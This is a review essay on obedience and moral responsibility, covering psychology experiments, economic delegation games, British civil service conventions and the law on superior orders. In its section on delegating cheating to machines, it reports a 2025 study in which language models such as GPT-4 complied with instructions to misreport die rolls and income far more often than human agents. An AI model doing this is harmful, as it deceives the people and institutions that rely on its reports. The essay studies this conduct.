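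In *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) used a similar procedure with 144 Rwandans born after the 1994 genocide, half living in Rwanda and half in Belgium. Again, participants who felt more responsible refused more often, while their estimates of the delays did not predict refusal. However, more than half of the participants could not do the timing task reliably.

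The comparison between the two countries counts against felt responsibility as the main explanation for whether people follow orders. Participants in Belgium refused 36 per cent of the orders to give a shock and those in Rwanda refused fewer than 4 per cent, yet the two groups felt about equally responsible. Attitudes to authority are a plausible explanation for the difference, because people who deferred less to authority refused more.

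Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians in a brain scanner and found that the cadets disobeyed less. The money the cadets earned from the shocks went to a charity of their choice, so greed is unlikely to explain their obedience, though some may have wanted to raise money for the charity. Cadets who felt more responsible refused somewhat more often, with correlations of about 0.3.

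People in this study judged the delay to be longer when they refused an order than when they obeyed, and the difference was larger among cadets. Taken at face value, this means they had a weaker sense of agency when they defied the experimenter, the opposite of what one would expect if obeying made people feel like instruments. The statistical support for this result was weak, but it is another reason for caution about the timing measure.

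A smaller scanner study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), compared free choices with ordered ones and found no reliable difference between soldiers and civilians in brain activity linked to the sense of agency. Both groups had a weaker sense of agency under orders. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* reports that the sample was 19 cadets and 24 civilians, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The cadets were also training to be officers, who learn to take responsibility for their actions. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, said an earlier study had found a weaker sense of agency among low-ranking soldiers.

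### Beetles in a coffee grinder

Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, returned to deception, but with insects. They told 45 people in Würzburg that the study was about what destruction feels like. Each participant ground some coffee beans and then a paper crane in an electric grinder. The experimenter then handed over seven live beetles in test tubes and told the participant to grind them one at a time. A hidden double bottom kept the beetles away from the blades, so none were harmed.

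Half the participants received only the instruction. The others received almost the same instruction with a reminder that they were free to decide. Without the reminder, 22 of 23 people carried out the instruction, compared with 7 of 22 with it.

The experimenter's acceptance of responsibility does not seem to explain why people obeyed. In one group, he said "Follow my instructions. I am responsible" only to people who had objected or refused, and 19 of the 23 never heard it. In the other group, he told 17 of the 22 people, "I want to emphasize: I am responsible. The decision is yours." Only two of those 17 went on to grind the beetles.

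In both groups the experimenter was willing to accept responsibility, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone takes it away from people. He varied whether refusing would count as defying him. Participants who were reminded that the decision was theirs could keep the beetles alive without disobeying anyone. In Van den Steen's terms, the reminder reduced the penalty for disobedience, which could explain the result even if nobody felt more responsible.

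A second experiment with 61 people produced a smaller difference. Without the reminder, 22 of 31 people ground the live beetles, compared with 11 of 30 who heard it. Nearly all of the difference came from the initial instruction, which 19 people obeyed at once without the reminder and 5 obeyed at once with it. Among those who hesitated and heard the experimenter's further prompts, about a quarter gave in whether or not he added that the decision was theirs.

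This time the participants also rated how much they had contributed to the destruction and how responsible they felt. Those who ground the live beetles gave themselves high ratings, often the maximum, and felt more responsible for the live beetles than for the coffee beans or for dead beetles they ground afterwards. Milgram's agentic state would require people to hand responsibility to the experimenter, and Götz and colleagues conclude that these participants had not done so. They also reported unpleasant feelings after the task, and their skin conductance, a sign of stress, rose.

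The comparison with coffee beans is weaker evidence than it looks. People may rate their responsibility for grinding beans as low because it hardly matters who is responsible for a ground bean. Similarly, Caspar's participants rated their responsibility at only 56 per cent when they acted alone and their key press only sounded a tone.

A better comparison is between people who ground the beetles on a plain instruction and those who did so after hearing they were free to decide. If orders reduce felt responsibility, the first group should have felt less responsible, but they did not. However, the groups had only 22 and 11 people, and many ratings were near the top of the scale. The 11 may also have cared little about beetles.

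### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked about responsibility. Each of Caspar's participants gave shocks both freely and on orders, then rated their responsibility for the two side by side. Someone who has just given herself 87 per cent for her free choices will naturally give a lower figure for the orders. Götz's participants experienced only one version, so they had no freer choice for comparison. An employee who obeys an instruction is usually in the same position, because she hasn't also done the task without being told to. An experiment that gave Caspar's two conditions to different people would show how much of the gap between the ratings remains.

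The orders also differed in how much they left people to decide. Caspar's experimenter told the agent which key to press each time, and the agent could not know whether the next order would be to give a shock. Götz's participants knew the whole task from the start and had time to think about it. They also had more to do themselves, since the task was to pick up seven beetles and drop them into the grinder.

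One third of the Rwandan participants signed a document saying they understood they could disobey, but this made no clear difference to how often they refused. Hardly anyone in Rwanda refused in any version, so the procedure may not have been able to show an effect there. Nobody in the other versions explicitly ordered participants to obey or urged them on when they hesitated, so the signers may also have learned little from the document.

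By contrast, in pilot studies by Tricoche and colleagues, nobody disobeyed in the scanner, because participants thought that refusing would spoil the research. The researchers then added a statement to the instructions that ended, "ultimately it is your decision." All of the cadets who took part afterwards refused at least one order to give a shock. This suggests that some people obey because they do not realise they are allowed to refuse, although it was not a controlled comparison.

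## Delegation games: who is blamed when one person decides and another acts

In the experiments with real shocks and live beetles, participants reported how responsible they felt. An employee deciding whether to follow an order may care more about whom other people will blame. The claim about obedience assumes that other people will mostly blame whoever made the decision. Economists have tested this assumption by letting one participant delegate an unfair choice to another, then letting the people who lose out pay to punish either of them.

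### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player, whom economists call the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player and 1 each to the other two, the receivers. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it.

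In the versions with punishment, one of the receivers could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. After an unfair split, that was her only point. The receivers said in advance what they would do in every possible situation. The table shows the average number of points they took after an unfair split.

| Version of the game | Dictator chose the unfair split: taken from dictator / second player | Dictator delegated and the split was unfair: taken from dictator / second player |
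|---|---|---|
| Main version | 4.27 / 0.75 | 1.31 / 3.96 |
| Ten rounds with changing groups | 3.43 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 3.09 |
| Dictator could not choose the unfair split himself | – | 1.53 / 2.85 |
| Dictator could delegate only to a die | 4.64 / 0.35 | 2.98 / 0.68 |

In the main version, delegating reduced the dictator's punishment for an unfair split by about 70 per cent, and most of the punishment fell on the delegate instead. Delegating was also the dictator's most profitable choice, earning him 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split himself and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. A delegate who chose the unfair split kept about 5.04 points, hardly more than the 4.80 he would have kept by choosing the fair split, while the dictator who had delegated to him kept 7.69.

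Only 17 per cent of dictators delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56 per cent did when the receivers could. Over ten rounds, the receivers did not become harsher toward dictators who delegated, and the rate of delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

Some firms sell this service openly. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the website of the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. The company advertised that these executives could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start without the resentment those decisions caused.

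### How much each player raised the chance of an unfair split

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that explains most of this pattern. Under it, a player is responsible to the extent that his move made the bad result more likely, given how people usually play.

Suppose a receiver expects 20 per cent of dictators to choose the unfair split and 50 per cent to delegate, and expects 40 per cent of delegates to choose it. Before anyone moves, she puts the chance of an unfair split at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the dictator delegates, the chance stays at 0.4. A delegate who then chooses the unfair split raises it to 1, and is fully responsible.

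If the dictator cannot choose the unfair split himself, the chance of that split starts at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Delegating now doubles it to 0.4, and the delegate raises it to 1 by choosing the unfair split. The dictator contributed 0.2 of the total rise of 0.8, so he bears a quarter of the responsibility. Receivers did punish delegates less in this version. They also punished dictators more, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

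This measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were and 21 per cent for a measure based only on the outcome. But it understated how much receivers blamed dictators. When calculated from the expectations of a separate group of students, the dictator's share of responsibility for an unfair split after delegation was only 2 per cent in the main version. The receivers aimed about a quarter of their punishment at him, presumably because he could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

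Receivers were even less forgiving when the decision-maker delegated to a die, although the die was no more likely than the human delegates to produce an unfair outcome. Delegating to the die, which can't be punished, reduced the decision-maker's punishment by only about a third.

### Agents with little control

Nobody ordered the delegate in this game to choose the unfair split. He was free to choose the fair one, and the receivers punished him for not doing so. This suggests that people blame whoever they think made the choice. If so, an employee who carries out an order would avoid blame only to the extent that other people think her boss made the choice for her.

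In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) studied agents who had more reason to do what the principal wanted. In three experiments, principals repeatedly either decided for themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. In the Zurich game, by contrast, receivers who could punish got a fair split about as often with delegation (61 per cent) as without it (63 per cent). Principals who hire can look for an agent who will be selfish on their behalf, which the Zurich dictators couldn't do because they couldn't pick their delegates.

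According to Bartling and Fischbacher, the usual explanation for Hamman's result is that the principal feels less responsible because someone else decides, while the agent feels he is just carrying out orders. If so, neither of them feels responsible, so responsibility hasn't moved from one to the other. The evidence is mixed, since the commanders in the shock experiments by Caspar and colleagues rated themselves highly responsible for what others did on their orders.

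In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill, 2015), participants read about Congress delegating policy to an administrative agency and rated how blameworthy each was. They blamed Congress significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it brought about the same outcome directly, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change that outcome. Blame therefore depended on more than who made the choice.

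Hill used stories because he doubted that the games measured blame at all. A player who takes points from a dictator may want to even out the payoffs, without thinking that the dictator did anything immoral. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but they can say that Congress is to blame without giving anything up, whereas the Zurich receivers gave up their last point to punish someone. Principals escaped some of the blame under both methods.

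The blame a principal escapes doesn't necessarily fall on the agent. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to give the recipient. Observers punished dictators less for this than for keeping the $10 directly. But they could punish only the dictator, so the experiment doesn't show whether they blamed the intermediary instead or just blamed everyone less. An employee who follows a harmful order therefore can't know from this experiment how much of the blame her boss avoids will fall on her.

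Using an intermediary can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a decision maker could have a spokesperson announce the split. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news.

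### Credit for the decision and for carrying it out

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to grant favours themselves. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) tested the second half of this advice in *Receiving Credit* by running the Zurich game online with American students and letting receivers hand out rewards. Receivers rewarded dictators more for choosing the fair split themselves than when a delegate chose it, so someone who delegates a decision gives up credit as well as blame. However, the rewards cost receivers nothing, and they gave some even after unfair splits, so the size of a reward is only a rough guide to how much credit they thought a player deserved.

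In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues gave 144 people a story based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig explodes and pollutes the sea. One company had made all the decisions about installing the faulty rig, another had installed it and a third owned it. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the deciding company the highest score, 79, but also gave the installer 61 and the owner 46. The deciding company had also failed to trigger a device designed to prevent spills, which may explain some of its extra blame.

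Gantman and colleagues then adapted a well-known story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In their version, a company's chairman decides on a profitable programme, which the vice president plans and carries out. Half the participants read that the programme harmed the environment as a side effect, and half read that it helped. They rated how much blame or praise each man deserved and how much he had intended the effect, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a responsibility score. Participants also set a fine or reward as a share of each man's monthly income. These are the results from the larger of two experiments, with 164 people.

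| | Chairman (decided) | Vice president (carried it out) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | 73 | 64 |
| Responsibility for benefit | 29 | 54 |
| Fine for harm | 66% | 52% |
| Reward for benefit | 30% | 47% |

The chairman got plenty of blame for harm but little credit for good. The vice president got nearly as much credit as blame, and in the smaller experiment, with 56 people, his scores were almost identical (77 for harm and 75 for benefit). Gantman and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms than those who make them. The wording of the story may also explain the difference, because Knobe's original chairman says that he cares only about profit, which gives readers little reason to credit him for the benefit.

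For the claim about obedience, the amounts matter more than the asymmetry, because credit and blame both add to a person's stake. If the vice president expected to be treated as these participants would treat him, he would have 52 + 47 = 99 per cent of a month's income at stake, and the chairman 66 + 30 = 96 per cent. So carrying out someone else's decision does not in itself free a person from blame and credit, as the claim assumes. An organisation has to arrange that, for instance by promising not to judge staff by results they didn't choose.

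Observers may spread credit for a success more widely than blame for a failure. Gantman and colleagues cite a study in which readers blamed a failed investment on the chief executive but divided the credit for a successful one among the chief executive and the people who had advised on it and carried it out. An employee who expects this has little blame to fear if her boss's plan fails, but she still has a reason to resist a plan she doesn't believe in, because she would miss out on the credit for a success.

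### When following orders feels worse

Observers tend to blame the person who decides more than the person who acts, but people who imagine being the one who acts do not always agree. In *Feelings of Culpability* (2021), Maayan Malter, Sonia Kim and Janet Metcalfe asked 1,490 people to imagine programming a self-driving car or, as a mayor, setting a COVID-19 policy. Some had to choose between two options that would each put someone at risk, while others were told by a superior which to choose. All then learned that people had died as a result, and reported how culpable they would feel.

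People who had followed orders felt worse than those who had made the decision themselves, whichever option they had been given. The researchers had expected the opposite. When participants judged somebody else in the same position, however, they held the person who had made the decision more culpable. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Malter, Kim and Metcalfe report that when they asked participants for their reasons, some gave answers such as "I should have pushed back on the CEO."

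This is hard to reconcile with Milgram's view that people under orders shift their responsibility to the authority. However, the measure of culpability combined responsibility with guilt and regret. People who choose for themselves can pick the option they think is better, while some of those under orders had to carry out the one they would have rejected. They could regret that without feeling more responsible for the deaths.

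*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* found the opposite. People who chose freely rated their responsibility at 6.28 out of 7 on average, while people who had to move a slider to a choice already made for them rated it at 2.14. Each person took part in only one condition, so the gap can't come from participants comparing the two, as it might in Caspar's experiments.

Nobody could argue with the slider, though, whereas a programmer can argue with a chief executive. Perhaps people feel excused when they see no alternative to following an instruction, and feel worse when they think they should have resisted it. Employees can usually object, so many may be more like the programmer. But Malter's participants were told to imagine a disaster that had already happened. An employee placing an order may not think about how she would feel if it went wrong, and regret can stop her from obeying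 only if she anticipates it.

### Telling people and machines to cheat

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Most tested honesty by showing participants a die roll and paying them more for reporting a higher number. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Among those who used a machine, the share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

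| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's reports to train it on | about half |
| By setting a priority between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" explicitly tells the machine to lie. Moving a setting toward profit earns the same money without the participant saying what the machine should do, much like the superior in the fertiliser-plant story who told his manager only to save money. Some participants may not even have thought of the setting as an instruction to lie.

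The machine could not take the blame, so people evidently behave worse even with no one else to hold responsible. But others might not be so ready to excuse them. The Zurich receivers took more than twice as many points from a dictator who delegated to an unfair die as from one who delegated to an unfair person.

The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, then gave these to human agents and language models. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die task, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In a second task, about reporting income for tax, the rates were 26 per cent for human agents and 61 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than people. Newer models have replaced all four and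 may behave differently.

The human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction's writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. Most still refused to cheat, even though the idea was someone else's, presumably because they objected to cheating itself. Those who complied may have wanted the money, thought the lie trivial, or felt that the other person was responsible.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models complied more because machines don't bear moral costs, at least not in the way people do. But having no reason to refuse doesn't explain why a model complies. Even a person with no stake in the outcome has some reason to obey, such as keeping her job or avoiding an argument. GPT-4 had no job or bonus at stake. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions but refuse certain kinds, and its 93 per cent compliance shows that this training rarely led it to refuse a request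 to misreport a die roll.

This also affects how cheating can be prevented. General appeals to ethics often failed to stop the models from cheating, and a line in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in that task worked best. Human agents could instead be fined for false reports, which would give them a reason to refuse to cheat whatever their instructions said. A line in a language model's input warning that it will be held responsible may well change what it does, but the model would have no fine to pay, so the effect would depend on how its training had shaped its response to such warnings.

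## Soldiers and civil servants: rules that place responsibility above or below

In the delegation games, receivers decided whom to punish after an unfair split. Governments usually settle beforehand who will answer for a decision, and they do this in opposite ways for civil servants and soldiers. In the British civil service, ministers take the credit and blame for policy, which makes it easier for officials to carry out whatever a minister decides. Under the law on superior orders, soldiers can be punished for obeying some orders, which gives them a reason to refuse.

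### The official and the political leader

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted the honour of an official with that of a political leader. He held that an official who thinks an order is wrong should tell his superior, but if the superior insists, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Weber thought the state's administration would collapse without this self-denial. A political leader's honour lies in taking personal responsibility for what he does, which he may not pass to anyone else.

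Weber's official obeys in the strict sense, because he carries out the order while still disagreeing with it. Elsewhere in *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber says that two personal interests, pay and social honour, tie a staff to its ruler, and he treats the fear of losing them as decisive. In Van den Steen's model, that loss would be part of the penalty for disobedience, since an official who refuses an order loses both whether or not the policy works. Weber's official can also take pride in carrying out a policy well even if it fails.

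Weber thought one drawback was that good officials made poor politicians, because their training had taught them to carry out decisions without taking responsibility for them.

### Ministers and anonymous officials

Britain has a similar division of labour by constitutional convention. A minister answers to Parliament for what the department does. Civil servants advise the minister in private and keep their jobs when the government changes. Their code requires them to serve the government to the best of their ability, whatever its party.

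British governments nationalised the steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953 and nationalised it again in 1967. An official could have worked on all three schemes without embarrassment, because nobody outside the government knew what she had advised. If the newspapers had credited her with the first nationalisation, that would have given her a reason to want it to last and the ministers who reversed it a reason to distrust her.

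Anonymity reduces an official's stake in the outcome but doesn't remove it. She may care a great deal about the steel industry, and her seniors judge her advice and work when they decide whom to promote. This kind of assessment is closer to process accountability than to outcome accountability.

The convention protects some officials better than others. In 1954 an inquiry criticised named officials over Crichel Down, an area of land in Dorset that the government had bought compulsorily before the war and would not sell back to the family that had owned much of it. The agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the House of Commons that a minister must protect an official who has carried out the minister's explicit order or acted properly under the minister's policy, but need not defend one who has done something reprehensible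 without the minister's knowledge.

An official is therefore protected from blame as long as she does what the minister wants, but may lose that protection if she acts on her own. Similarly, the furniture buyer lost £1,000 for a late delivery only if she had departed from her instructions.

The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a department, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the permanent secretary considers poor value, the official must ask the minister for a written direction. Once the minister gives it, the official has to make the payment, but responsibility for the decision passes to the minister.

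In 2015, for example, Richard Heaton of the Cabinet Office asked for a ministerial direction before paying a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable young people. Two ministers directed him to pay, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money. The government published the letters, so the public could see that he had advised against the grant.

This is Weber's procedure with a written record. The official objects, the minister insists, and the official obeys. The record protects the official from blame and gives the minister more to lose, since he can no longer say that nobody warned him.

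### When officials lose their anonymity

Ministers sometimes let officials take the blame. In October 1995 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, after a critical report on prison escapes. Howard argued that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. Lewis complained that Howard had constantly interfered in operations. He sued for wrongful dismissal and won a settlement.

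In 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of COVID-19, and the exams regulator used a statistical formula to adjust teachers' proposed grades. After an outcry, the government abandoned the adjusted grades. The head of the regulator resigned, and the prime minister removed the permanent secretary of the education department. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, however, kept his post for another year.

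In both cases, the politician stayed and officials left. This shows that officials' anonymity is less secure than the convention implies, but two cases can't show whether naming officials makes their colleagues less willing to carry out policies they disagree with. Any effect should depend on whether officials expect blame whenever a policy fails or only when they didn't follow their instructions.

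Officials who fear blame may also stop giving frank advice. In *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, Huber reports that retired Admiral William McRaven has warned that unexplained firings of senior American officers discourage candour and make military miscalculation more likely. His warning rests on long experience but is hard to check, because officers and officials usually give advice in private.

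### Orders to commit a crime

Weber's procedure needs a limit, because a superior might insist on a crime. Italian law sets one, as Spena (2026) explains in *Blind, Responsible, or Tragic*. A civil servant who considers an order plainly unlawful must object and give reasons. If her superior repeats the order, she must carry it out unless the criminal law forbids the act. For example, she might have to issue a permit by a procedure she thinks irregular, but she must not forge a signature on it, even if the order is repeated.

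Soldiers need a similar limit, but armies train them to obey quickly and can imprison them for refusing. At Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, many of the Nazi leaders on trial said they had followed Hitler's orders. Under the tribunal's charter, this was not a defence, although judges could consider it in sentencing. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule as Principle IV of the Nuremberg Principles, under which an order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him."

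Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, whether an order excuses a subordinate depends more on what he knew than on whether he could have refused. The order excuses him only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the excuse mainly concerns war crimes. Ceccaroni (2026), in *Neither Heroes nor Perpetrators*, calls this a partial opening toward a defence that international criminal law had rejected, and argues that the duty to resist cannot normally depend on heroism.

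The American rule is similar. Following an order is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, traces the lesson to the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said he had acted on his captain's orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the standard should be a person of the "commonest understanding," so that the army would not punish dull soldiers for poor judgement. The appeal court upheld his conviction because even the most ignorant soldier would have known he could not lawfully kill those people.

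These rules still let soldiers obey most orders without investigating them. A driver whose commander tells him to take a sealed lorry to the next town does not have to check what is inside. If it holds looted paintings, he has a defence, because he didn't know and an ordinary person wouldn't have known either. If the commander tells him to shoot prisoners, the order gives him no defence. In Simon's terms, the law leaves a wide zone of acceptance for routine orders but excludes manifest crimes from it.

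The driver's liability does not depend on whether his mission succeeds. Van den Steen's model predicts that soldiers who lost pay for every failed attack would have more reason to disobey any order they expected to fail, and few armies could function like that. Liability for manifest crimes gives soldiers more reason to disobey only when they are ordered to commit such crimes. Legal liability worked in much the same way in the later Utrecht experiment, where it made participants far less willing to harm a job applicant.

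Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, another ABIDE paper, describes the criminal penalty as a counter-threat, which gives a soldier who fears his commander a reason to fear a court as well. But Vallini points out that orders also guide people. In a war, where the ordinary rule against killing no longer applies in the same way, a soldier may not know when he is allowed to kill until he receives an order. If his unit has been burning villages for months, another order to do so may not strike him as criminal, and then the threat of punishment for manifest crimes has little effect on him.

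### Answering to superiors and to victims

A soldier may have to answer to his superiors for disobeying, and to a criminal court for harm he causes by obeying. Spena argues that each of two traditional models of obedience increases one of these liabilities and reduces the other.

Under what he calls blind obedience, the subordinate is an instrument of his superior's will. The army punishes him severely for disobeying, but the superior bears nearly all the criminal responsibility for what the subordinate does on orders. Under responsible obedience, the subordinate must check whether an order is lawful before carrying it out. He has more room to refuse, but if he obeys, he shares the criminal responsibility as his superior's accomplice.

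A change from blind to responsible obedience should therefore encourage refusal by lowering the penalty for disobedience and making obedience riskier. But soldiers can face a high liability whether they obey or disobey. American soldiers can go to prison for carrying out a manifestly unlawful order, and under the military's Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate disobeys an apparently lawful order at his own peril.

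Spena considers both models unrealistic. Blind obedience treats the subordinate as a machine, while responsible obedience can treat him as if nobody had power over him. Spena proposes a third model, "tragic obedience," in which subordinates still have to judge their orders, but courts recognise how hard it can be to refuse one. A subordinate can normally trust that his superior knows the law and is acting in good faith. He loses this excuse if he is certain that the order is criminal, or if the crime is so blatant that he could not reasonably have missed it.

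The hardest cases are orders that are criminal but not obviously so. Some Italian scholars think that a soldier must carry out such an order if his superior repeats it. Spena disagrees. He argues that a soldier who fails to carry out a criminal order commits no offence, even if the crime was not obvious, and that a soldier who obeys has an excuse if he reasonably trusted the order. This is fair to both, but the soldier who refuses cannot be sure he is safe until a court agrees that the order was criminal, because if it was lawful, he has disobeyed a valid order.

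### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress who had served in the military or intelligence services posted a video telling troops they could refuse illegal orders. They did not say which orders they meant. At the time, the United States was attacking boats it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, and the government had sent National Guard troops into several American cities. One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they worried about their own liability for operations such as the boat strikes. President Donald Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death," according to ScheerPost's *Just follow orders or obey the law* (2025).

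Although the lawmakers had described existing law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Senator Kelly in January 2026 for having "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank and pension. Rizzo, in *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*, reports that a federal grand jury declined to indict the six lawmakers in February, and that two days later a judge blocked the proceedings against Kelly as a violation of his freedom of speech.

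The government appealed, arguing that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed that he was encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders (Bloomberg Government, *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges pointed out that military academies teach what Kelly had said (Cole, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*, 2026). The judge's order was still in force in September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

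The case concerns what a retired officer may say, so it won't settle when a serving soldier may refuse an order. It may still affect how soldiers see their choices. A soldier who watched the video learned or was reminded that he might be held responsible for obeying an order. If he then saw the government try to cut a senator's pension for saying so, he may have concluded that it would treat a private who refused an order far more harshly.

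Most service members already seem to know the principle. UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty troops and found that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even under orders to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). The lab released the results in August 2025, before the video, so the lawmakers cannot have influenced the answers. When troops described in their own words how they would recognise an illegal order, more emphasised international law than American law, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025).

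Knowing about the duty is much easier than acting on it. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, lab director Charli Carpenter called it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. A soldier answering a questionnaire has no officer in front of him and can imagine as flagrantly unlawful an order as he likes.

Calls to a hotline give some idea of what troops worry about when they face real orders. After the boat strikes began, callers asked Lenore Yarger, who has counselled service members for the GI Rights Hotline for 25 years, whether such orders were legal and whether they would be held accountable for following them. The United States and Israel began a joint military operation against Iran on February 28, 2026, and that spring calls more than doubled to the highest number in the hotline's history, according to Mother Jones' *More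 and more veterans say their duty is to resist Trump* (2026).

Yarger said the hotline could not promise callers that they wouldn't be accused of a crime for obeying or punished for refusing. The callers were worried enough to ask for help, so they do not represent the whole military. Some wanted to become conscientious objectors because their beliefs about war had changed, which is different from thinking that a particular order is illegal.

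The government can also lower the risk of obeying. Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, mentions a Reuters report that the Justice Department had drafted a legal opinion supporting immunity for troops who took part in the boat strikes. If soldiers believe they have immunity, they have less reason to refuse, whether or not the strikes are legal.

### Judging an order in time

A soldier often has only moments to decide whether an order is lawful, and his commander usually knows more about the target than he does. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* notes that troops have no training in legal nuances and learn to obey almost automatically. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may still be punished, even if he sincerely believed it was illegal.

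Two British cases from the Iraq war show how much more a soldier risks than a civil servant by refusing to take part in a war. In March 2003 Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the invasion was illegal. She later taught and wrote about international law. In 2005 Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a Royal Air Force doctor, refused to go to Iraq because he also considered the war illegal. He could not simply resign. The judge at his court-martial ruled that British forces were by then in Iraq with the authority of the United Nations, so his orders were lawful, and the court sentenced him to eight months in prison.

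A soldier's choice depends on the likely punishments and on how likely he thinks it is that the order is criminal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order is either lawful or manifestly criminal, that the soldier cannot tell which, and that he wants only to minimize his expected time in prison. If he refuses a lawful order, he will go to prison for a year. If he obeys a criminal one, he has a 1 in 20 chance of a 20-year sentence, or one year on average. He should therefore refuse if he thinks the order is more likely criminal than lawful.

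If the chance of being sentenced for obeying is 1 in 100, the soldier should refuse only when he is more than 83 per cent sure that the order is criminal. If he is certain of immunity, he should never refuse. Real soldiers also care about the people they might kill, and some will refuse whatever the odds. But the example shows that a severe penalty for obeying has little effect if prosecutions are rare and the army reliably punishes refusal.

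The army could make refusal safer by punishing mistakes less. If the sentence for refusing a lawful order fell to three months, and the chance of being punished for obeying a criminal one was the original 1 in 20, the soldier should refuse once he was more than 20 per cent sure that the order was criminal. He would then take part in fewer crimes. But if his judgement was accurate, four in five of the orders he thought 20 per cent likely to be criminal would be lawful, and he would refuse them all if he were slightly more suspicious.

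In many cases, lawyers disagree about whether an order is lawful. The Trump administration considers the boat strikes legal, for example, but many experts do not. A soldier who takes part in such an operation can argue that it was not manifestly illegal. If he refuses and a court finds the order lawful, he has no such protection. The law therefore gives him more reason to obey a doubtful order than to refuse it. The threat of punishment for obeying works best for orders such as shooting prisoners, which many soldiers would hesitate to carry out anyway.

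Training might help soldiers tell the two kinds of order apart. Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, suggests teaching them to carry out normal orders at once, but to notice quickly when an order looks suspicious and then stop and think. He considers it reasonable to punish people only for manifest crimes, but thinks subordinates should begin to question an order well before it becomes manifestly criminal. He leaves open how well people can learn this skill and wants cognitive scientists to study it.

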